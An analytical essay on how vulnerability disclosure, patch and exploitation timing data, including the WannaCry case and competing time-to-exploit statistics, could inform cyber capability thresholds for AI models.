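# Using Patch and Exploit Timing Data to Set Cyber Capability Thresholds for AI

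## The dates in a vulnerability's life and why they matter for AI thresholds

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a software error that attackers can use to break a system's security. Vendors fix flaws by releasing patches, and attackers target machines whose owners have not installed them. AI models can now write some of the code for such attacks, so developers have set capability thresholds for hacking, which are levels of ability at which they commit to further assessment or extra safeguards. They set these thresholds mostly by judgement and by task success rate, the share of test tasks that a model completes. Timing data could also inform them. For more than two decades, security researchers have recorded when flaws became public, when patches came out and when attacks began. These dates can help estimate how much sooner a model would let attackers strike, and how many machines would still be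 vulnerable at that point.

A complete record of one flaw would hold nine dates. A programmer introduces the error. Someone discovers it and reports it to the vendor, whose engineers fix the source code and then release a patch that users can install. At some point the flaw becomes public knowledge (disclosure), usually under a public identifier called a CVE. Someone may publish an exploit, code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Attackers may use an exploit against real targets (exploitation). Each owner of an affected system may or may not install the patch.

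The order of these dates varies, and hardly any vulnerability has all nine on record. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation, using a database that their employer, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, helps to maintain. They found a disclosure date for 98% and a patch date for 15.7%, but no vendor notification date for any of them.

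### WannaCry

WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, spread around the world on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in the Windows component for sharing files over a network. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), lists affected versions as far back as Windows Vista but does not give the date the flaw was introduced. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had used EternalBlue, a tool built on the flaw, for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw in early 2017, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

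Microsoft released the patch, *MS17-010* (2017), on 14 March, and the flaw became public the same day. On 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published a large set of NSA hacking tools, as Roberts (2017) reported in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*. Microsoft pointed out in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that the March patch already covered EternalBlue. WannaCry struck 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch.

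WannaCry still hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's health service. It disrupted at least 80 of 236 health trusts. Most of the infected health service machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched. The service's IT body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but it had no power to make them. Releasing a patch and installing it are separate events, and WannaCry did all its damage in the time between them.

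A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is available. An n-day has a public patch that many systems have not yet installed. The WannaCry flaw was a zero-day that the NSA held for about five years, and it was an n-day by the time of the outbreak. Public records did not show the earlier period. On the day of the leak, Ullrich (2017) noted in *ETERNALBLUE* that Microsoft's March bulletin had marked all the flaws it covered as unexploited, and that Microsoft had not said who reported them.

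Later records are no better as a guide to when attacks began. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, the KEV catalog, which federal agencies use in deciding what to patch; CISA (2026) revised the rules for that in June. A flaw goes on the list when there is evidence that attackers are actively using it, as CISA (2022) explained in announcing 15 additions on 10 February 2022. The WannaCry flaw joined the catalog that day, almost five years after the outbreak. (The catalog itself dates only from November 2021.)

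So "time to exploit", the interval from disclosure or patch release to first exploitation, can vary widely for a single flaw, depending on what counts as first exploitation. Counting from the patch, it is 59 days if WannaCry was the first attack, 1,794 days if the KEV listing date is used, and about minus five years if the NSA's use counts. Mistaking the publication of the exploit for an attack would give 31 days. For 2,401 of the 3,756 vulnerabilities to which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could attach an exploitation date, that date is only the day a catalog listed the flaw. At best, it is the latest date on which attacks could have begun.

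### Why a patch helps attackers

A patch has to change the faulty code, and anyone can compare the code before and after, which programmers call a diff. If the new version checks the length of some input and the old one didn't, an attacker learns where the flaw was and roughly what kind of input would set it off. The attacker still has to produce that input and turn the resulting failure into control of the machine. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug."

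How hard the comparison is depends on the software. Open-source projects publish readable code, often with a note on each change. For closed products such as Windows, an attacker has only compiled programs and must reconstruct what the code does. This traditionally took an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can do it. Defenders have relied on this delay because the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on a given system, can last months or years.

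Xiao and colleagues cite the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry outbreak as an example of how slow it used to be to derive an exploit from a patch. But WannaCry's exploit came from material stolen from the NSA, as Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) confirmed two days after the outbreak, so nobody had to derive it from the patch. The 59 days are therefore poor evidence of how long a skilled person needs to work backwards from a fix, though they are good evidence that two months was not long enough for everyone to patch.

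Turning a patch into an attack takes several stages, and studies of AI models stop at different ones. A proof of concept is code that triggers the flaw without necessarily giving an attacker anything useful. In their tests on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Xiao and colleagues counted a proof of concept as successful if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. They set a much higher standard for an exploit, which had to read a secret from a file that the JavaScript sandbox cannot reach.

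Even when a working exploit exists, attackers may not have used it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public exploit code as the supply of attack technology and exploitation as its use. It notes that the two are only loosely linked, since many flaws with public exploits are never attacked and many attacks use unpublished code. Confusing the two can badly distort a dataset. In a first run of their measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one data feed had listed published exploits as attacks, and that these entries made up 40% of all their exploitation dates. After they corrected the error, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

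### Fixed first, disclosed later

Microsoft disclosed the WannaCry flaw and released its patch on the same day. In open-source software, the fix usually becomes visible before the flaw is disclosed, because developers work in public repositories. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap. It started from all 359,627 CVE records published since 1999, kept those that link to a patch on GitHub, and retrieved the patches for 26,803. For 97.1% of these, developers had committed the fix before the CVE record came out. The median gap was 18 days and the mean 147, so a minority of fixes were public long before the corresponding CVE record. About 70% of the patches included no test files, which leaves users without an easy way to check whether they are affected.

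The sample covers about 7% of all records and is biased towards early fixes, because a record can link to a patch only once the patch exists. The study also treats the CVE record's publication date as the disclosure date, though a project may have announced the flaw elsewhere earlier. Even so, smaller studies also found that fixes usually come before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this in 268 of 312 cases, or 86%.

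However, most users cannot install a fix that exists only in a source code repository. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguished the date a fix entered the source code from the date it was released, for flaws in Maven, a large collection of Java software packages. Of 593 flaws with every date on record, 553 (93%) had a fix in the source code before disclosure in the US National Vulnerability Database, but only 487 (82%) had a fixed release by then. The other 66 flaws with a fix in the code were disclosed before ordinary users had a release to install, although attackers could already read the fix.

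Users could protect themselves by updating in the weeks between fix and disclosure, but 85.3% of the 1,677 updates that Hasan and colleagues could date came after disclosure. Attackers could also use those weeks, but 43% of the fixes carried no public sign that they concerned security, so attackers would have to pick them out from all the routine changes. A model that reads code cheaply makes that sorting easier.

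The starting date matters less where patching is slow. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux kernel flaws that carry over to Android phones, measures exposure from both the original fix and the disclosure of the CVE. Disclosure typically came only weeks after the fix, and measuring from disclosure instead made little difference. Most of the delay was in getting fixes from Android's common version of the kernel to Google's Pixel phones.

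### Survival curves and censored observations

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles vulnerability reports, has worked out the orders in which such events can occur. Its *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* covers six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit is public, and attacks occur. They can be arranged in 720 orders, but only 70 are possible because, for example, a fix must exist before anyone can install it. *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, also from CERT/CC, counts how many of twelve preferences each possible order meets, such as having the fix in place before attacks occur. The history of the flaw that WannaCry exploited meets five of the twelve if the NSA's use of the flaw counts as an attack, and nine if it doesn't.

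CERT/CC acknowledges that the model covers the order of events but not their timing. The model also treats installation as a single event, although some machines got the March 2017 patch within days and others still lacked it in May. A survival curve instead shows the share of systems still unpatched, or of flaws still unexploited, at each time after a starting date.

For example, a study might track ten machines for 30 days after a patch is released on day 0. One machine gets the patch on day 2, two on day 5, and one each on days 9, 14 and 20. Another stops reporting on day 7, still unpatched, and the last three are still unpatched on day 30. The four unpatched machines are censored observations, which means that observation stopped before they were patched, so we know only a minimum time to patch for each.

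It is tempting to drop the censored machines and look at the six with known dates. Their median is 7 days, which is far too optimistic, because the slowest machines are exactly the ones left out. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each machine for as long as it was in view. If $n_i$ machines are unpatched and under watch just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ of them get the patch that day, the share still unpatched at time $t$ is

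$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Day | Unpatched and under watch | Patched that day | Share still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 35% |

The curve falls below one half on day 14, so the median is 14 days, twice the naive estimate of 7. Calculating a mean would require guessing about the machines that were never seen to patch. The method also assumes that machines that drop out of view resemble the rest, which is doubtful because unmonitored computers probably don't get patched.

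Researchers deal with censoring in various ways. *Aftershock* reports lower bounds for phones that still lack a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* includes a flaw in its sample only if the data cover the whole period of interest after publication, which avoids censoring but excludes the newest cases. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) redraws a public dataset as curves showing, for each year of disclosure, the share of flaws not yet exploited after a given number of days. The dataset contains only flaws for which an exploit or attack eventually turned up, so every curve must fall to zero, and none of them shows the chance that a new flaw will be attacked. The data also end on 1 July 2026, so a flaw disclosed that May could be included only if someone exploited it within two months. Recent flaws would therefore appear to be exploited faster even if attackers had not sped up.

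### From a capability test to a threshold

Suppose attackers start using an exploit against the ten machines on day 21, when about 35% are still unpatched. If an AI model lets them start on day 3, 90% are unpatched. But if it only moves the attack from day 30 to day 21, the share stays the same, because no machine was patched between those days. The same skill at writing exploits, and even a similar number of days saved, can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many machines get patched during those days.

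A capability threshold depends on uplift, meaning how much access to an AI model improves an attacker's results compared with the tools already available. Anyone could download EternalBlue after it leaked on 14 April 2017, so a model able to rebuild it would have added little from then on. The same model could have added a lot in the month before, because an attacker working from Microsoft's patch might have struck weeks ahead of the leak, when more machines were unpatched than during the WannaCry attack in May.

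*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software vulnerabilities, suggests that the critical delay may now be the time it takes to deploy a fix, since people have built exploits from public fixes within hours. Those were demonstrations, though, and attackers also have to do what Xiao and colleagues list: find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. A capability test shows whether a model can build an exploit, but harm depends on whether attackers can have it built and in use before most systems are patched. The central question is whether anyone can measure the speed of attacks and the speed of patching well enough to base a threshold on them.

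## How soon flaws are exploited after disclosure

In 2026 Google put the average time to exploit at minus 7 days, while Luxembourg's incident response centre (CIRCL) reported a median of 298 days. Most of the difference comes from what each measured. Some datasets count from the release of the patch and others from the publication of the CVE record. The end point may be the first known attack, the appearance of exploit code, or the day a catalog listed the flaw. The datasets also cover different flaws and periods.

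Most measures of the time between disclosure and exploitation have fallen steeply since 2018, and people in the security industry often call this a collapse. The actual size of the fall matters for AI thresholds because a model that builds exploits in hours gives attackers little extra speed if they already strike on the day of disclosure, but could give them a lot if they usually need weeks.

### Mandiant's series and its negative mean

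Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, tracks the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. The mean was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020–21 and 32 in 2021–22, according to SecurityBuzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows*. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an average of five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released."

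A negative mean shows that zero-days strongly affect the average. Mandiant analysed 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and that it had tracked as exploited. Attackers used 97 of them before a patch was available and 41 only afterwards (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). But averaging the two groups together hides how each one is changing.

Suppose attackers first exploited the 97 zero-days an average of 14 days before the patch and the 41 n-days an average of 30 days after it. (These two averages are invented.) The mean for all 138 is about minus 1 day. It falls to minus 7 if the zero-day average moves to 22.5 days before the patch, or if the share of zero-days rises from 70% to 84%. In both cases the n-day average is still 30 days, so attackers have not become faster at exploiting patched flaws. The zero-day interval can also lengthen for reasons unrelated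 to attackers' speed, such as a vendor taking longer to release the patch or investigators finding older traces of an attack.

A single case can also shift the mean substantially. The NSA used the WannaCry flaw for about five years before Microsoft patched it. One such case among 138 would lower the mean by 13 days, more than the mean changed from 2023 to 2025.

The date of the first attack is also a poor guide to when most attacks happen. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws were public, attacks on them increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after the patches came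 out. Mandiant's statistic counts only the first of these attacks, but quick patching could still have stopped the later ones.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) bases its metrics on the firm's investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more skilled intruders than attacks in general. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that first-exploitation dates are rarely published, and that some are known only to the month or quarter. Mandiant therefore regards its 2023 figures as conservative, meaning the true intervals were probably shorter.

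### Stopping the clock at exploit code or a catalog listing

Other datasets measure the time to an event that is easier to date than an attack, such as the publication of exploit code. In 2020, Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 CVE identifiers and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that the median time to publication of the exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. The mean is much higher because a minority of the exploits appeared very late.

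Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also measured the time to public exploit code and got a median of 610 days, about 300 times the other measurement of nominally the same interval. They included only the 1,337 flaws that had evidence of exploitation and whose exploit code came after disclosure. Their database dates code mainly from one public archive and from channel posts, so it misses exploits that appeared elsewhere first.

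The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalog. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) shows that the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The sample includes only severe flaws (those scoring 7 or more out of 10 on the standard severity scale) that were published in the year in question and later added to the catalog. Attacks may have begun well before the listing, so a shorter interval could mean that attackers exploited flaws sooner or that CISA listed them sooner.

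The definition also treats the two years unequally, unless Rapid7 tracked flaws from both for the same length of time after publication. A flaw published in December 2025 had little time to enter the catalog before the report came out, a year less than one published in December 2024. The 2025 data would then be missing flaws that were slow to enter the catalog, which would lower the mean in particular.

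Microsoft's figure is the hardest to interpret. Its 2026 Digital Defense Report puts the median time between a flaw being "discovered in the wild" and its weaponisation at well below 24 hours, according to DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026). The report generally covers July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). A flaw discovered in the wild is usually one that attackers have been caught using. If the phrase has that sense here, an exploit already existed at the start of the interval, and the figure may describe how quickly others copied it. An earlier edition gave an average of 14 days, as Security Affairs reported, but in a discussion of the time from a flaw's announcement, so the two figures don't form a trend.

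Attackers still make heavy use of old flaws, even though they may now start targeting new ones within hours. In the 2026 report, 58% of detections linked to the five leading CVEs that Microsoft examined related to a single flaw disclosed in 2020, as DIGIT notes.

### The Zero Day Clock

The steepest fall in time to exploit appears on the Zero Day Clock, a website whose call to action many prominent security figures have signed. *Certifying Ghosts* reproduced the site's data as of 1 July 2026, which covered 3,549 CVE-exploit pairs. The median time to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. Over the same period, the share of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

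The last two results are the same finding, because a median that treats earlier exploits as zero must be zero once more than half of the flaws have an exploit by the day of disclosure. As of February 2026, the Zero Day Clock computed the interval by subtracting the flaw's publication date in the US National Vulnerability Database from the earliest date in any of its exploit sources. It then set negative results to zero before taking the median. Mandiant keeps its negative values, so the two series are not comparable below zero. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that some of the zeros come from rounding to whole days.

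The site also fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians, and the curve reaches one day in 2028. Its R² is 0.98 (1 would be perfect), but this is little evidence that the curve fits recent years, because a least-squares fit depends mostly on the largest values. Those are the medians of hundreds of days from the first few years, which also have the worst data. A curve that starts near 771 days and reaches one day in 2028 would still be at roughly a week in 2025, when the recorded median was already zero.

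Brian Martin, who writes as Jericho, made that last point in a long critique, *Zero Day Clock*. Martin works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the site's sources. He likes the idea of the project but argues that the chart "shows more of a data skew than anything else", though he concedes that this is almost impossible to prove without the raw data.

One objection is that the site defined its measure in two ways, with different start and end points. Its main page described the time from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and another page described the time from public disclosure to the availability of a confirmed exploit. The site's sources have also changed. The February 2026 method accepted the creation dates of public proof-of-concept repositories, while the version that Jericho examined excluded proofs of concept. According to *Certifying Ghosts*,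 a later note on the site says that the timestamps for early years come from a database of exploit code kept by the company VulnCheck. So the medians for different years may not measure the same event.

Jericho also objects to using CVE dates as disclosure dates, because a CVE record can appear long after a flaw becomes public. One record numbered for 1999 covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that was disclosed in 1983. Using the later date makes attackers look faster than they were. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw on 1 March, an exploit appears on 5 March and the CVE record comes out on 10 March. The true interval is 4 days, but the Clock's method gives minus 5, marks the flaw as a zero-day and enters it in the median as zero.

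An error of that size is too small to explain the fall from 771 days to a week, but it could explain much of the final drop from a week to zero. For 2024, the site listed 320 zero-days, while VulnDB, which records actual disclosure dates, listed 89.

The long intervals at the start of the series have a different problem, which is that almost nobody kept a systematic list of exploited flaws in 2018. VulnCheck did not exist until 2021, and CISA's catalog opened that November. Attacks that nobody dated at the time could be added to such lists only years later. A flaw disclosed in July 2018 that CISA listed on the catalog's first day would get an interval of more than 1,200 days, even if attackers had been using it within a week. These delays largely disappear for flaws disclosed after the lists existed, so the median falls even if attackers don't change their behaviour.

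*Certifying Ghosts* tests whether the fall depends on the Clock's way of dating exploits, though it is not a reply to Jericho. It measured the time from CVE publication to the catalog listing for 1,632 exploited flaws in the EU's vulnerability database. The median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023, and it has stayed in single digits since. However, 99.8% of those flaws are also in CISA's catalog, so the paper treats the result as a check on the dating rule, not as confirmation of the trend from a second source.

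Even that may overstate the drop. CISA's catalog did not exist for most of 2021, so many of that year's flaws could be listed only after a delay. From 2022, the first full year without this problem, the median fell from 24 days to single digits. That drop is still substantial, but much smaller than the fall from more than two years to zero.

### What the CIRCL study could date

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL recorded the source of each date in their study, which makes the study the best guide to what conclusions such data can support. As of 3 November 2026, the evidence of exploitation for their 3,758 vulnerabilities came from several catalogs and about 56,000 individual reports, some of them Telegram posts that a language model had classified.

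Most of the resulting exploitation dates are catalog listings, and only 875 are first detections by sensors such as honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. A honeypot can date only attacks on itself that happen after someone switches it on. Another 343 dates come from posts labeled by the classifier, and nobody has measured how often its labels were right.

Catalogs also add flaws in bulk. CISA's catalog listed 287 on its first day, and one import added 2,523 entries to CIRCL's database on a single day in June 2026. Of the exploitation dates, 1,041 fall on days like these and don't show when attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded them before calculating any intervals.

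For 2,389 of the remaining flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 298 days after disclosure, and the middle half of these cases ranged from 28 to 1,317 days. For another 69 flaws, the evidence came before disclosure, typically by about four days.

The 298-day figure is compatible with the Clock's median of zero for 2025 because it pools flaws from all years, including old ones that someone only recently saw attackers using. It is a poor estimate of how long attackers wait, since most of the end dates are when a flaw was listed, and attacks may have started much earlier. But it shows that evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure, which a study of the newest flaws cannot show.

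Patch dates are even scarcer. Only 590 flaws (15.7%) had dates for both a patch and exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed 135 with bulk listing dates and 89 for which both events fell on the same day in an unknown order, leaving 366. The patch evidence came first in 307 of these, by a median of 188 days, and the exploitation evidence came first in the other 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

The 7.6 days for these 59 flaws is mostly the time from a catalog listing to a distributor's fix, rather than the time vendors took to fix zero-days. For 50 of the 59, the exploitation date is the date of a catalog listing. For 42, the patch date comes from Red Hat, which packages open-source software for its customers and often releases a fix later than the original project does. The first attacks and the first fixes may both have come earlier than the recorded dates, so the true exposure could be longer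 or shorter.

The study's corrections show how sensitive such results are to labelling errors. In the first run, 40% of the exploitation dates came from exploits published in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The program that collected them had no label for proofs of concept, so it stored them as attacks. Relabelling them cut the number of flaws with exploitation evidence from 5,620 to 3,574. Among flaws with exploitation evidence before the patch, the median interval fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

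Separately, 375 entries in a catalog called Previdian mistakenly had the CVE's publication time copied into the listing date field. Including these entries would have raised the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. The Zero Day Clock listed CIRCL's reports among its sources in February 2026, so such errors can spread from one dataset to another.

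The main datasets compare as follows:

| Source | Start | End | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Patch release | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Mean −7 days (estimate) |
| Householder and colleagues, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure | Publication of exploit | 3,164 flaws with public exploits | Median 2 days, mean 91 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Severe flaws published in 2025 and later listed | Median 5.0 days, mean 28.5 |
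| Microsoft, cited by DIGIT | "Discovered in the wild" | Weaponisation | Not comparable with the others | Median well below 24 hours |
| Zero Day Clock, cited by *Certifying Ghosts* | CVE publication | First exploit in its sources | Flaws disclosed in 2025 with a known exploit | Median 0 days |
| EU database, cited by *Certifying Ghosts* | CVE publication | Catalog listing | Exploited flaws published in 2023 | Median 5 days |
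| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure | First evidence of exploitation | 2,389 flaws from all years | Median 298 days |

### Why recent flaws always look fast

Catalogs that started late distort the data for the oldest years. The data for the newest years are truncated because a flaw is included only after someone has exploited it, so flaws that will first be exploited long after disclosure are still missing.

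An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that, of all the flaws that attackers eventually exploit, they attack 40% at a steady rate over days 0 to 10 after disclosure, and the other 60% at a steady rate over days 10 to 1,460, which is four years. By day 10 they have attacked 40%. To reach half, they need another 10 percentage points from the slow group, which is a sixth of it and takes a sixth of the remaining 1,450 days. The true median is therefore

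$$10+\frac{0.10}{0.60}\times 1450\approx 252\text{ days}$$

Now suppose that a researcher watches the same flaws for only 180 days. By then attackers have used all of the fast group but only 170/1,450 of the slow one. Together these make up

$$0.40+0.60\times\frac{170}{1450}\approx 0.47$$

of the flaws that attackers will eventually use. The median of the visible cases is the day by which half of that 0.47, or about 0.235, had occurred. This falls inside the fast period, at $10\times 0.235/0.40\approx 5.9$ days. The median has dropped from 252 days to about 6, and the attackers have done nothing differently. The mean drops from 443 days to 18.

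If $F(t)$ is the share of eventually exploited flaws that attackers have used by day $t$, the median observed in a study that stops at day $T$ is the day $m$ at which $F(m)=F(T)/2$. Applying this to groups of flaws of different ages, all observed on the same date, gives the following results.

| Time since disclosure | Share of eventual exploitation seen | Median among cases seen | Share of cases seen with attack by day 10 |
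|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100% | 252 days | 40% |
| 3 years | 85% | 69 days | 47% |
| 2 years | 70% | 9 days | 57% |
| 1 year | 55% | 7 days | 73% |
| 180 days | 47% | 6 days | 85% |

Plotted by year of disclosure, these medians would look like a collapse, with a steep early fall followed by several years in single digits, roughly as in the Clock's series.

The Clock's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much truncation could matter there. Half of its 2018 flaws had their first recorded exploit 771 days or more after disclosure. Flaws disclosed in 2025 had been observed for at most 18 months, about 546 days, by the July 2026 snapshot. If the 2018 flaws had also been observed for only 18 months, at most half of them would be in the dataset, including all of the 19% with an exploit at or before disclosure. The share exploited by disclosure would then be at least 38%, so equal observation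 time would remove at least 19 of the 35 percentage points between the 2018 figure and the recent 54%.

That calculation assumes the long intervals from 2018 are accurate. If they arose mostly because catalogs started late, as Jericho argues, then the 2018 median of 771 days is wrong, and the fall from it is exaggerated for that reason instead.

A study can avoid truncation by giving every year's flaws the same observation time, for example by counting only attacks within 180 days of disclosure and leaving out flaws disclosed more recently than that. It can also treat flaws that have not yet been exploited as censored observations and draw a survival curve. The first method works with a list of exploited flaws if the list gives the dates of disclosure and first exploitation. The second also needs data on unexploited flaws, and most published series start from lists of exploited ones.

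### The share of flaws that attackers ever use

Those lists include only a small share of disclosed flaws. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured CIRCL's database, 3,690 of its 418,263 CVE records (0.9%) had evidence of exploitation. The share stays small even with a larger catalog. Jericho counted 6,810 exploited flaws in VulnDB, against 4,621 in VulnCheck's catalog and 1,536 in CISA's. More than 800 of the VulnDB flaws have no CVE identifier, and the remaining 6,000 or so would be about 1.5% of CIRCL's total.

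These figures are minimums, because some attacks go unnoticed, others are never cataloged, and recently disclosed flaws may be exploited later. But unless detection is extraordinarily poor, attackers never use the great majority of published vulnerabilities.

The sources disagree on whether the share is rising. *Certifying Ghosts* finds that it fell from about 1.5% to under 1% in the Zero Day Clock's data. Rapid7 finds that it rose from less than 0.1% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2025, counting only severe flaws published and exploited in the same year. Both trends have weaknesses. Recent flaws in the Clock's data have had less time to be attacked, and the number of published CVEs has grown quickly, with nearly 40,000 in the first half of 2026.

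Rapid7's count of exploited flaws rose from 7 in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. In the EU database, which is almost a copy of CISA's catalog, the number of exploited flaws published each year is in the low hundreds. Rapid7's 2022 count is far below that, so changes in what Rapid7 recorded probably explain much of the twentyfold increase.

Because only a small share of flaws are ever known to be exploited, few new flaws are urgent even when the median time to exploit is short. Suppose attackers will eventually be known to use ten of a thousand newly disclosed flaws. If half of the ten already have an exploit on the day of disclosure, as in the Clock's recent data, the median time to exploit among the ten is zero, but only five of the thousand flaws are urgent that day. The chance that any particular flaw is under attack is then 0.5%.

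The median time to exploit could also miss a large change in what attackers do, or even move the wrong way. If AI models made it easy to write exploits for old flaws that nobody had bothered with, attackers would use more flaws, many of them years after disclosure. The median would then rise even as the danger increased. A better measure would group flaws by how long they had been public and track the share of each group first exploited in a given month.

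### How much of the fall is real

Truncation removes late cases from the data without adding early ones, so the number of flaws attacked quickly is more informative than their share. The Clock's data includes about 52 flaws from 2018 with an exploit by the day of disclosure (19% of 273), and Jericho found 320 zero-days on the site for 2024. Better record-keeping since 2021 must account for some of that sixfold increase, and the use of CVE dates probably accounts for more. VulnDB's count of 89 zero-days for 2024 is much closer to the 97 that Mandiant tracked for 2023, though Mandiant counts attacks before a patch rather than before disclosure. The evidence supports a figure of roughly a hundred zero-days a year better than one of several hundred.

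Nor does every series show a steady increase in early attacks. Rapid7 has also studied a hand-picked set of flaws that attackers used against many organisations. They exploited 52% of the new ones before a fix was available in 2021, and 53% in the period from 2023 to early 2024, according to Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024). On that evidence, attackers were already beating the patch about half the time in widespread attacks five years ago, and had not become much better at it by 2024. (Whether AI has changed this since is a separate question, and most of the fall in the Clock's series had happened by 2023, before AI agents could do much of the work.)

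A substantial share of exploited flaws are first attacked before a patch is available or within days of disclosure. Both Mandiant's and Rapid7's data show this, and correcting for truncation would not remove those cases. Some acceleration since 2022 is also plausible. Rapid7's median fell by three and a half days in a year, and the EU figures fell from 24 days to single digits, although both comparisons are biased towards shorter times for newer flaws. The claim that attackers needed two years in 2018 and need no time now is unsupported, and so are forecasts based on that curve.

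A threshold for AI models also needs a narrower number than any of these medians, because a model that turns patches into exploits can't speed up attacks that began before the patch existed. It could shorten the time from patch to first attack among n-days, and Mandiant's 41 cases from 2023 are the most direct evidence on that interval. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were most likely to exploit these flaws within a month of the patch and had exploited nearly all of them within six months. Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the date an exploit became public and the date attackers used it. Some of the delay must therefore come from something other than writing the exploit, and a model that only writes exploits faster would not remove that part.

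## How long fixes take to be released and installed

A machine can stay vulnerable because the vendor has not released a patch, or because the machine's owner has not installed it. Vendors often take about three months to fix a flaw that a researcher reports privately, but only days or weeks once they know of an attack. Owners patch about two thirds of affected machines within four weeks of CISA listing a flaw as exploited, but patching then slows sharply. The owner's delay matters most for AI models that build exploits from patches, because attackers usually get the patch when everyone else does.

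### The vendor's delay

The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has released a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* used these records to time the fixes for 658 flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026. Researchers often give a vendor 90 days before they publish details. For flaws reported before April 2026, 13 large US organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, released a fix within 90 days in 28% of cases, and other vendors did so in 35%.

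The study averages the logarithms of the delays, which converts back to about 109 days for the large organisations and 97 for the others. True delays are probably longer, because a flaw enters the sample only after the vendor has fixed it. Some of the delay comes from release schedules. Microsoft releases patches monthly and Oracle quarterly, so a finished fix can wait weeks for release.

Vendors move much faster when attackers are already using a flaw. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) collected 937 records of zero-days from the past 20 years and report that the flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.2, with a range of 1 to 834. About a quarter took more than 30 days. The interval seems to start when someone discovered the flaw, and attackers may have been using it long before that.

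The 9-day median is less reliable than it seems. Jibunoh and colleagues write that vendors patched 47.7% of the flaws within a week, or 63 out of 344, but 63 out of 344 is 18%. The percentage is probably right and the count wrong, since a 9-day median means that about half the fixes took 9 days or less.

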